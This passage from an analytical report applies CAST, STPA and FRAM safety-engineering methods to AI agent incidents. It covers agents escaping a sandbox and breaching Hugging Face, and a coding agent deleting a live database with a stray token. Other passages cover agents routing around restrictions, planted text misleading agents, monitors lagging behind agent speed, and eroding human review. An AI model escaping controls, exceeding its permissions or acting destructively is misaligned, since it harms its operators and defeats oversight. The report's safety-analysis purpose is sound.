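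| Rewards for breaking limits | Retrain the model | Score how an agent did a task, and warn those who will test the model later | Expand the use of graders that assess how a task was done |

The rogue-model remedies are sensible but incomplete. OpenAI withdrew the main model, and it would have been reckless to keep using it. But another persistent model could have encountered the same tasks, the same store and the same divided response. The Decoder reported that METR proposed an inquiry into training. That inquiry would look further into the causes than the rogue-model reading does, and a CAST investigator would need its findings to explain the agents' part in the accident.

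OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, goes further than the company's August plan. It describes training without live internet access, a safety review before a model moves to its next stage, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviews could catch an outdated assumption about a sandbox, but not necessarily a hasty restart within a stage, like the one on 7 July.

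OpenAI wants agents to ask for clarification, but an agent in an automated test can do this only if somebody is there to answer. Its plan also relies on models to recognise impossible tasks and includes less about removing such tasks beforehand. Four outside organisations will examine OpenAI's models, training, monitoring and evaluations, but their work, as ITPro describes it, does not include how staff escalate warnings or approve restarts.

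The new rule for severe alerts addresses the events of 27 June most directly. Under the rule, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The June alert was genuine, so following the rule strictly would have stopped the run. But a responder who believes that network searches are normal in a hacking test might call the same alert a false positive. The rule will work only if OpenAI also tells responders which behaviour is unacceptable even in such a test.

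OpenAI has some evidence that its monitoring has improved. When it replayed the July activity through its expanded system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test favoured the system, because OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying the same incident. An alert also doesn't ensure that anyone stops the agents, and the break-in happened two weeks after the June alert. A real case in September is stronger evidence. The system flagged a model in training within 15 minutes of it reaching the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

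### Objections to CAST

CAST takes a lot of work. Covering five controllers on three dates already requires fifteen separate accounts, each describing what the controller believed and what feedback it had, and most of those for OpenAI are incomplete. Even Leveson prints only part of her Moerdijk analysis, "for practical reasons". She argues that the effort is worthwhile because systemic weaknesses contribute to many different accidents, so correcting one prevents more than a repeat of the last event. That argument is convincing for a large AI company after a serious break-in, but a firm the size of PocketOS would need a much shorter version of CAST.

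The result also depends on the analyst, who has to decide where the system ends, which groups count as one controller and how far up the control hierarchy to go. The internal team of 26 May could be grouped with the evaluators, grouped with security or treated as a separate controller, and each choice suggests a slightly different fault in communication. Leveson complains that published comparisons of STPA with an older method often use teams new to STPA, who do it badly, so she partly concedes that the method needs skilled people. A written control structure does at least let other people see and dispute the analyst's choices.

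CAST does not rank causes by probability or share of responsibility. Leveson regards such probabilities as misleading for software and human decisions, and she expects the broadest benefit from correcting systemic weaknesses. Her three levels therefore roughly order fixes by long-term value, but they are a poor guide to what to do first. For example, on 20 July OpenAI needed to cut off the package store before it reformed its reporting lines.

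The most serious complaint about CAST is that it can spread the causes of an accident so widely that none stands out. Managers could welcome a finding that "the system" failed, since nobody in particular would then have to change. Leveson answers this with the control structure, in which each controller has a stated responsibility and the authority to carry it out. She lists diffuse responsibility among the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion, so an analysis that leaves responsibility diffuse fails by her own standard.

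In the OpenAI case, the decisions to let the run continue on 27 June and to restart the tests on 7 July stand out. Each time, somebody could have prevented the break-in by keeping the tests stopped, without knowing anything about Hugging Face. CAST has no formula for identifying such decisions, so the analyst has to choose them and justify the choice.

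## STPA: finding an agent's unsafe actions before an accident

CAST can only start once something has gone wrong. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same idea of control loops to a system that has not yet had an accident, ideally while it is still being designed. In four steps, the analyst decides which losses to prevent, draws who controls what, lists how each command could be dangerous, and works out why someone or something might still give a dangerous command.

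The command that deleted PocketOS's database is a good test of STPA because it is simple and its consequences are known, although knowing them makes the analysis easier than it would have been beforehand. The example here is a similar company, whose coding agent works in a staging environment and can send the command "delete storage volume" to the company's data storage provider.

### From losses to a control structure

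Suppose the company wants to prevent two losses: its customers lose their bookings, or it breaks privacy law. The analyst first works out which states of the system could lead to them:

- H-1: The live service cannot reach current customer data.
- H-2: The company still holds customer data that it should have erased.

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping this list to about ten hazards at most and never using the word "unsafe" in one, since a hazard should specify what "unsafe" means. "The agent misreads a label" doesn't belong on the list because it is one possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who starts from particular causes can easily overlook others.

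Inverting each hazard gives a constraint. The first constraint is that the live service must always be able to reach current customer data. The second is that if it can't, somebody must notice and restore the data before customers need it. At PocketOS, Crane noticed in time, but the restoration came too late.

The second step is to draw a diagram of the system. The operator gives the agent tasks, instructions and permissions. The agent sends commands to the provider's server, which acts on the volume, and information returns at each level. An arrow from the operator to the agent means only that the operator can give instructions. Leveson and Thomas stress that the diagram does not assume instructions will be followed, so it suits an agent that may read a rule and break it.

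Drawing the diagram can expose missing information before the analyst considers any accidents. The analyst gives each controller a responsibility, asks what the controller must know to carry it out, and then looks for the source of that knowledge. For example, an agent responsible for removing storage that it created for a task must know who created a volume, which services use it, and whether another copy of the data exists. If nothing in the design supplies one of these facts, the design has a flaw.

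### Four ways to get a deletion wrong

In the third step, the analyst looks for circumstances in which each command in the diagram would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways, three of which apply to a deletion.

| Type | Unsafe control action for "delete storage volume" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent does not delete a temporary copy of customer records when the task that needed it is over | H-2 |
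| Given when it should not be | The agent deletes a volume while the live service is using it | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | During a move to new storage, the agent deletes the old volume before the new one holds all the data | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because a deletion is a single command with no duration | None |

The temporary copy is easy to leave out. A company that reacted to the PocketOS incident by forbidding its agents to delete anything would keep its live data safer, but old copies of customer records would pile up.

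The duration type is meant for actions that a controller sustains, such as braking. Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't make deletion a sustained action, but it gives the customer a new command, "cancel the deletion", which can come too late. A safeguard that adds a command therefore needs its own analysis.

Each entry on the list of unsafe actions must state the actual circumstances that make the action unsafe, since most deletions are harmless. At this stage, an entry shouldn't say "The agent deletes a volume that it wrongly believes to be staging", because the belief is only one possible reason for the action. The analyst also can't drop an entry just because a safeguard exists. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so deleting a live volume stays on the list however good the backups are.

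Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but even if they are right, the claim covers only the types. An analyst still has to think of the move to new storage, and no rule guarantees that this will happen.

### From an unsafe action to a requirement

Reversing the second entry in the table gives the rule that the agent must not delete a volume while the live service is using it. Such a rule does little if it appears only in the agent's instructions. In the fourth step, the analyst asks why the agent might break the rule.

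One scenario closely follows the PocketOS incident. The agent is fixing a credential problem in staging and decides to delete a volume. It believes the volume belongs to staging, because nothing in its context shows which services use the volume and it doesn't check. It uses a token it found that was issued for another job. The provider's server accepts the token and deletes the volume, and the live service loses its data.

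The second scenario concerns the move to new storage. The agent tells the server to copy the old volume, and the server replies that it has accepted the request. The agent takes this to mean the copy is finished and deletes the old volume while the copy is still running. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes that its previous command worked.

*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a flaw of the same kind that Google found in Google Maps. A program compared each new list of road closures from an outside supplier with the previous list, and sent Maps only the differences. If the command to close 25th Street got lost, the next comparison would show no difference, because both lists contained the closure. The program would never resend the command, and drivers would see an open road even though every component had worked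 as designed. Google corrected the design before this caused an incident.

The two deletion scenarios lead to at least five requirements:

| Cause in the scenario | Requirement | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not know which services used the volume | The server must list those services before it accepts a deletion | Storage provider |
| The agent could ignore such a list | The server must refuse to delete a volume while a live service is using it | Storage provider |
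| A token for another job worked | A token must permit only the operations that its job needs | Storage provider, and the company when it creates the token |
| The agent took "accepted" to mean "finished" | The server must report when a copy is complete and how many records it contains | Storage provider |
| Nothing compared the two volumes | A program that the agent cannot alter must compare them before the old one can go | The company |

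An agent could get around the second requirement by detaching the volume from the live service and then deleting it. "Detach volume" is also a command, so the analyst has to apply the same steps to it.

Some scenarios begin with a command that was right when the agent sent it. The agent might finish the move properly and delete the old volume, but the server might also delete that volume's backups, including the only copies of last month's records. A better model would not prevent this loss. If the company also cares about security, the analyst asks how an attacker could falsify the information that a controller receives. An agent receives its information as text, so a planted sentence saying that a volume is obsolete might be enough to mislead it.

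PocketOS could not have met most of these requirements because it did not control Railway's server, though an STPA of its own system might have led it to keep a recent backup elsewhere. Railway could have met nearly all of them without predicting that an AI agent would come across a stray token. Worst-case reasoning requires only the assumption that some program with a valid token might one day send the wrong deletion request. But Railway had already documented that deletion was immediate, so STPA would have helped only if it had led someone there to treat known behaviour as a hazard.

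### What Google found in its own software

Google first used STPA in 2020. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by USENIX, describes a Google program that managed computing quotas. If a service regularly used less than its quota, the program reduced the quota. The obvious unsafe action was to reduce it below what the service needed. Google's engineers had worked hard on the formula for adjusting quotas, but they understood the usage figures it relied on less well.

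In 2021 the program received figures that were far too low for a critical service, and it scheduled a cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that a person could step in, but nobody received notice of the cut. When the cut took effect, it caused a major outage. The article's analysis seems to have come after the outage, so it does not show that STPA would have predicted the outage.

Railway's delay could fail in the same way, so an STPA of it would produce a further requirement that the provider tell a person about each pending deletion through a channel the agent can't use. Otherwise, an agent with access to the company's email could remove the warning.

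Missing feedback is a common finding. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that software developers usually design the path for commands with care and spend less time, if any, on the path for feedback. In one Google system, a diagram with only four boxes showed that one controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions.

STPA appears to take a moderate amount of engineers' time for a large company. The USENIX article reports that each analysis takes "engineer-weeks" of work and that Google found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage. Klein and colleagues report 26 hours of engineers' time for the road-closure system, compared with months of work if the flaw had surfaced in production. They also add a fifth step to the usual four, in which engineers plot each possible fix by effort and impact to set priorities, because the unsafe actions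 and scenarios don't show which fixes should come first.

Getting other teams to use the method was harder. According to Holthaus, only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop came, and most attendees did not try STPA on their own systems afterward. People in an earlier two-day course had trouble learning how much detail to put in a control structure. If Google's engineers find this difficult with in-house experts to help, a firm like PocketOS probably needs a ready-made analysis from its provider or from the maker of its coding tool.

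All this evidence comes from Google employees who promote the method inside the company. They can show the flaws they corrected, but no one can check how many of those flaws would have caused an outage.

### Gaps in the published plans of AI laboratories

Researchers have only recently begun to use STPA on AI. Rismani and colleagues made an early attempt in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), and later work has applied the method to agents that AI companies use internally.

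In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They had no access to a real company's internal records, so they based their example on public material, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, those companies' reports on individual models, and California and EU law. They applied STPA and a related method, STECA, as well as functional resonance analysis, which looks for gradual drift.

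Fleming set out STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) in 2015 for systems that exist only as a written concept. The analyst records every controller, command and source of feedback in the description, and notes what is missing or inconsistent. Carlucci and colleagues recorded 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents were fairly detailed about monitoring, sandboxes and code review, but much less detailed about who writes the policies these controls enforce and who notices when a series of small exceptions has weakened them.

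Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing the risk of catastrophe from internal use, and summarising it each quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting incidents to the regulator

California law already requires the risk summaries and the incident reports. A senior safety officer could approve temporary internal use of a model before its audit was complete, but the documents named nobody with the authority to cut that use back.

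Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly. The advice of 27 June to let OpenAI's test continue shows why these assignments matter, because it is still unclear who could have overruled that advice. If a regulator had asked in advance for the name of the person with that authority, OpenAI would at least have had to find out whether anyone had it.

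### A stop command that arrives too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the laboratory to three controllers (safety staff, a software engineer and the agent) acting on the company's code. They identified six losses, eight hazards and seven control actions. The one unsafe action they singled out for discussion is that the safety staff stop an agent only after it has produced something harmful. In one scenario, the staff recognise the danger but must wait for the company's decision procedure. In another, the warning reaches them late.

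In Carlucci and colleagues' generic laboratory, a person reviews a suspicious session roughly 30 minutes after it ends. That delay is about 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, and faster staff could not close the gap. Carlucci and colleagues derive the constraint that oversight must be faster than the agent for any action that matters to safety. Where it isn't, the company has to slow the agent down or hold its output until the checks have caught up. Delaying a deletion is a simple way to hold the output.

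The analysis also shows that a broad control action leads to a vague unsafe action. One of the seven control actions is "execute shell commands", which covers almost anything an agent can do on a computer, including deleting a volume. The corresponding unsafe action is executing commands beyond the scope of the task. That describes what happened at PocketOS, but it helps an engineer far less than an entry about deleting a volume in live use. A company analysing a real agent would have to split this action up. It could not list every possible command, but it could start from its hazards and identify the commands that lead to them most directly, such as those that delete data, overwrite it, send it elsewhere or grant access.

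Carlucci and colleagues had a language model draft about 250 loss scenarios, then checked them. A separate instance of the model grouped the scenarios into more general types, 35 of which appear in the final table. In one type, an agent blocked by a restriction finds another path that may defeat a safety control. The OpenAI agents had been doing this with the package store, and the paper came out in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. But the scenario is one entry in a long, unranked list, so it hardly counts as a prediction.

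Carlucci and colleagues deliberately gave no ranking. Estimating severity and likelihood would require incident records that only the companies have, and they thought figures based on public documents would look more precise than they were. They have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice, and they expect that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents.

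Using a language model to draft the scenarios saves labour but adds risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted hazard analysis tools and finds, for example, that a tampered system description could steer the results, or that the tool could email a report before validation errors are resolved. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a model's help can skew which scenarios people consider, and they treat the scenarios on their own list as candidates.

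### Tying lost control to properties of AI

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) tried to give analysts a starting point. They took one simple control loop, with people as the controller and an AI somewhere in the process they control, and asked how the properties of advanced AI could make each part of the loop fail.

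Speed is one such property. An AI may process information so much faster than its human controllers that their commands come at the wrong time or last for the wrong period. An AI's value is another, because an organisation that depends on a system will hesitate to switch it off. With the resulting table, an engineer can look up possible causes of a hazard, such as a shutdown command that doesn't work, and a regulator can look up which hazards a given property of AI contributes to.

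One row describes an AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended, and which obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals. Barrett and colleagues thus include misalignment as a cause, but they set aside the problem of aligning the AI. An analyst can still learn from this row that the shutdown command should not depend on the AI's cooperation.

The table also does not cover systems with several interacting AI agents, so it would have been of limited use in the OpenAI incident. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate it on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They did not compare it with other methods and do not claim it is the best. They argue that an analyst who can't draw a workable control structure has found a reason not to build the system, which is their answer to the objection that a sufficiently advanced AI might be impossible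 to control.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a more specific case, in which a company lets an agent of unknown trustworthiness run research experiments and the agent might send the company's secret code outside. Mylius took the scenario from an existing sketch of a safety case, so the analysis could be used to check what that kind of argument covers. According to Barrett and colleagues, the main finding is that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. That is a reason to use STPA to check a safety case, but a cause found on paper may never lead to an accident.

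### Whether STPA prevents agent incidents

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether STPA reduces the number or severity of incidents with AI agents. The studies by Carlucci, Barrett and Mylius show that people can apply the method to AI and identify plausible hazards, but none followed a real deployment to see whether acting on those hazards made a difference.

The evidence from other industries is more favourable. Leveson and Thomas write that in many comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, plus many others, and took less time and money. They also report that in some cases, analysts were not told that an accident had already happened, and only STPA identified its cause. These claims are hard to judge because Leveson created STPA, and their handbook gives no figures and refers readers to workshop presentations.

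This kind of blind test would be fairly easy to repeat for agents. Researchers could give analysts the documentation for a storage service and a coding agent from before a real incident, then check whether the analysts' results included the cause. A second group could use an ordinary security checklist, to show whether STPA had added anything. The researchers should also record how many other scenarios each group listed, because a team that lists 250 has a good chance of including the right one. The PocketOS incident is now too well known for a blind test, but an obscure deletion reported on a provider's support forum would work.

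Measuring actual incidents would take longer because serious ones are rare, and companies that volunteer for STPA are probably already more careful than average. A storage provider could instead count how many agent deletions its server refused and how many its customers reversed, before and after it introduced a requirement from the analysis. A fall in reversals, with no increase in permanent losses, would suggest that agents were deleting fewer things by mistake. A rise in refusals might only mean that the new check was working.

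## Functional resonance and drift: how working safeguards erode

A company could meet every requirement from an STPA and still have an accident a year later, because people keep adjusting safeguards as they work. A reviewer who has approved two hundred sound changes reads the next one faster. An administrator grants an agent an extra permission so a job can finish overnight. Both decisions are reasonable and nothing has failed, but the company is less protected than it was on the day of the analysis.

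### Migration, normalisation and drift

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers who demand efficiency push work away from economic failure, and staff who look for easier methods push it away from overload. These pressures move work towards the safety boundary. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that nobody knows exactly where that boundary lies, so Rasmussen's diagram also shows a perceived boundary, which may be in the wrong place.

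Rasmussen thought broken rules explained little about accidents. According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, he held that people never follow rules to the letter, so after any accident an investigator can easily find someone who deviated from a procedure.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and described a "normalization of deviance", in which departures from a safety standard gradually become normal within an organisation. O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers tried repairs, and that NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. NASA judged each instance of damage against what it had accepted before. Psych Safety emphasises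 Vaughan's finding that no rules were broken and nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

Dekker's "drift into failure" is a slow, incremental movement of an organisation's operations towards the edge of what is safe. Scarcity and competition drive it by influencing many small decisions. People don't stop the drift, and often don't notice it, because the technology is uncertain and the organisation around it is opaque.

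OpenAI's handling of the warnings in May, June and July does not seem to fit Vaughan's account of normalisation of deviance. In that account, each accepted deviation sets the standard for the next, but the responders of 27 June had apparently not heard about the May findings. The age of PocketOS's external backup looks more like drift. The copy fell a little further behind the live data every day, apparently without anyone deciding that three months was acceptable.

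### How FRAM works

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to look for such changes. The investigator divides the work into functions, or activities such as writing or reviewing code, and describes each one by up to six aspects. In code review, for example, many companies require a second person to approve a proposed change to a program (a pull request) before it joins the codebase, the company's shared code.

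| Aspect | Meaning | In code review |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A pull request |
| Output | What the function produces | Code that joins the codebase |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The automatic tests are running |
| Resource | What it uses up | Reviewers' time |
| Control | What regulates it | Rules on who must approve what |
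| Time | Limits on when it happens | The release date |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an aspect of the other. The developer's pull request, for example, is the reviewer's input. The investigator then asks how much each output varies in precision and timing, and traces how that variation affects the coupled functions. A vague task description, a slightly careless piece of code and a hurried review may each be within the normal range, but together they can let a serious flaw through. Hollnagel calls this resonance, after the way small pushes on a swing add up when they come at the right moments.

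### Six functions in an AI laboratory

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to the same generic laboratory they had analysed with STPA and STECA. Their model has six functions, four of which vary from task to task: a developer assigns work and submits the result, the agent writes and runs code, the company reviews and merges the changes, and a monitoring team examines the agent's sessions. In the two background functions, engineers provide computing power and logs, and safety staff and managers set the policies.

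Review is the only function that combines four independent sources in a single decision to accept or reject: the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's policies and, ideally, a risk score from monitoring. But monitoring happens after a session ends, so the score may arrive when the code is already in use. The policies govern all four everyday functions, so a lax policy can weaken all of them at once.

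FRAM fits AI agents badly because it normally treats technology as steady and people as variable. An AI agent varies as much as a person does and works at machine speed, so Carlucci and colleagues had to override the assumption that technology is steady.

They then asked what would happen if several functions were at the poor end of their acceptable range together, and arrived at four patterns:

- Controls loosen together. Permission exceptions accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review rules stay the same while the number of changes grows. The same pressures cause all of this, so the safeguards weaken in the same direction.
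- A gap opens when the company replaces the model. The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old model.
- The codebase comes to reflect the agent's own judgements. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, and over the months its tests and documentation become the standard for judging its later work. Any systematic mistake can end up in the tests that should catch it.
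- The agent's explanation anchors the reviewer, who reads it before or alongside the code and checks whether the code does what the agent intended. The reviewer may never ask whether the intention was right, however much time there is.

Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns. The first, in which an agent leaked secrets through the side effects of its work, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The second, the decay of the control software, amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

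A larger limitation is that Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they modelled work as companies describe it. FRAM is meant to model work as people actually do it, which an investigator has to observe. They also used a language model to help find couplings and suggest patterns. In addition, FRAM assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls. The four patterns are therefore hypotheses about what to look for inside a company.

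### One pattern, month by month

The example below, including its miss rates, is hypothetical. It shows how a company's controls could loosen together. In January, the company's agents write 400 changes, and its reviewers have 200 hours a month to read them. One change in 200 is harmful. A harmful change causes damage only if both the reviewer and the monitoring team miss it.

| Month | Agent-written changes | Reviewer hours | Minutes per change | Missed by reviewers | Missed by monitoring | Harmful changes that get past both |
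|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 400 | 200 | 30 | 10% | 10% | 0.02 |
| March | 600 | 200 | 20 | 20% | 20% | 0.12 |
| May | 800 | 200 | 15 | 30% | 30% | 0.36 |
| July | 1,200 | 200 | 10 | 40% | 40% | 0.96 |

By March the agents are writing 50% more changes, and reviewers keep up by spending ten minutes less on each. The company requires one approval per change, and every change still gets one. The monitoring team also has more to read, so it deletes some alert rules that have produced only false alarms. In May it raises the threshold for the remaining alerts. By July, reviewers are approving a change every ten minutes.

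In January the company could expect a harmful change to get through about once every four years. By July it could expect one almost every month, a 48-fold increase (3 × 4 × 4), because the number of changes had tripled and each of the two safeguards missed four times as large a share. If monitoring had kept to its January standard, the July rate would have been 0.24 harmful changes per month, or about one every four months. Keeping review at 30 minutes per change would have taken 600 reviewer hours.

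Each monthly change would have been too small to alarm anyone. A manager would have compared July's ten minutes with June's twelve, much as NASA compared each flight with the last. The table also understates the risk, because it treats the two safeguards' misses as independent.

### Measurements of human review

Something similar happened at a real company, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from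 a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The decline in review seems to have come more from the volume of pull requests than from trust in AI. Once the target was in place, an AI-written pull request was about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests that month. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, although this measure misses many defects. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which reflected the gain in speed but not the decline in review.

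*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects during the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of the reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

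Reviewers may have had good reason to approve more of the agents' code, because it may have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. A second analysis of the same dataset also weakens the idea that reviewers had stopped paying attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) confirmed the rise in approvals. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the paper found no decline on four measures of how informative those comments were.

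Other studies of public projects suggest the opposite. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the baseline for human-written pull requests, about 14 per cent, by early 2026. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of discussion over AI-generated code than over human-written code.

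Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agents' pull requests in popular projects, but a maintainer can read a change without recording a review. Reviews may also become less thorough even as more changes get one.

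*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has the closest evidence to Carlucci's laboratory. It covers public AI research and development code from 224 organisations, so it does not show how laboratories review their private code. Human review generally decreased as signs of automation increased. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it.

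### Permissions and approval habits

Permission exceptions are harder to study from outside, and most of the figures come from Anthropic. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern safe commands. But by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions and that users grant the agent more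 freedom as they gain experience.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Those who clicked fastest may also have reached the most prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

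Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic check that replaces most prompts. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of session length. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the check would still have let through 11 per cent. An automatic check removes one source of drift, but it also gives every user the same weak points.

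There is reasonable evidence that heavy use of agents can reduce the depth of human review, and some evidence that users loosen permissions over time. None of these studies followed review, monitoring and permissions in one organisation, so it remains unproven that all three loosen together. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers report the figures that would settle this, including the number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, the time taken to respond to alerts, and the number and age of permission exceptions. Under their proposal, an outside auditor would see the full data, and the public would see totals.

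### Evidence for the other three patterns

The OpenAI incident supports the idea that a new model can open a sudden gap, since OpenAI had tested its sandbox before it trained the more persistent model. One case cannot show how often this happens. The study by He and colleagues measured developers' output, not whether monitoring still suited the model, and it could not separate the effects of three model releases from the general growth in AI use.

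The claim that a codebase comes to reflect the agent's judgements is still conjecture. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests by April 2026, so it could be happening there, but that figure doesn't show that the tests have inherited the agent's mistakes. A company could check by planting known faults in its software and comparing how many its older, human-written tests and its agent-written tests catch.

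The evidence on anchoring is only slightly better. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) compared five agents' descriptions of their changes with reviewers' responses. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that this study found some features of the descriptions were associated with more engagement from reviewers and with different merge outcomes. Anchoring could explain this, but it could also be that better agents write both better code and better descriptions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that existing studies offer limited insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

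An experiment could distinguish between these accounts. Researchers would give all reviewers the same faulty changes, show the agent's explanation to only half the reviewers, and count the faults each group found. They would also need to vary the time allowed, because Carlucci and colleagues predict that the explanation will mislead even a careful reviewer who is in no hurry.

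## Normal accident theory: complexity, coupling and inevitable accidents

Drift explains how a well-protected organisation can become poorly protected. Charles Perrow made the more pessimistic claim that some systems will have accidents even if everyone keeps to the original standard. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) begins with an ordinary morning. Someone with a job interview cracks the coffee pot and locks the car keys indoors. The neighbour's car has a dead generator, and the buses are on strike. Each problem is trivial and has a backup, but together they leave no way to get to the interview. Perrow blames the connections between the problems rather than any one of them.

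### Perrow's argument

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Nothing people build is perfect. The design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment can all fail.
2. Designers therefore add safeguards, such as alarms and backups.
3. If the parts interact in complex ways, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no operator understands in time.
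4. If the parts are also tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone can stop them.
5. A system with both properties will therefore have a serious accident sooner or later, however well people run it.

"Normal" here means built into the system, and such accidents can still be rare.

Interactions are linear when a fault affects only the next step, as on an assembly line. They are complex when parts affect each other by unexpected routes, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. Coupling is tight when the work can't be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, and the only backups are those the designers built in. It is loose when people can pause, change the order or improvise a substitute.

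Perrow combined the two properties in a grid:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research and development firms |

A dam failure is easy to understand because the dam's parts interact in a linear way, but it is hard to stop because they are tightly coupled. The parts of a university often interact in unexpected ways, but they are loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix a problem, for example by finding another lecturer.

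Perrow defines a system accident as one that arises from an unforeseen combination of failures. His main example is Three Mile Island, where four failures interacted. Operators could easily have handled each one separately, and three had happened before. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Most accidents are component-failure accidents, which people could have prevented, whereas in the purest system accident "no one did anything seriously wrong". Perrow does not count Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them.

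Perrow concludes that society should abandon some systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, and sharply scale back others or redesign them to have simpler interactions and looser coupling.

An inevitable accident could still be centuries away. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites an objection by Shrivastava and colleagues that such an accident has no practical importance if the system will be retired long before it happens. For AI agents, how soon an accident is likely depends on the number of runs. If each run has a chance *p* of a serious accident and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, a company with 100 runs a day has about a 3.6 per cent chance of at least one accident in a year, while a company with 50,000 runs a day should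 expect about 18 accidents a year.

### PocketOS on the grid

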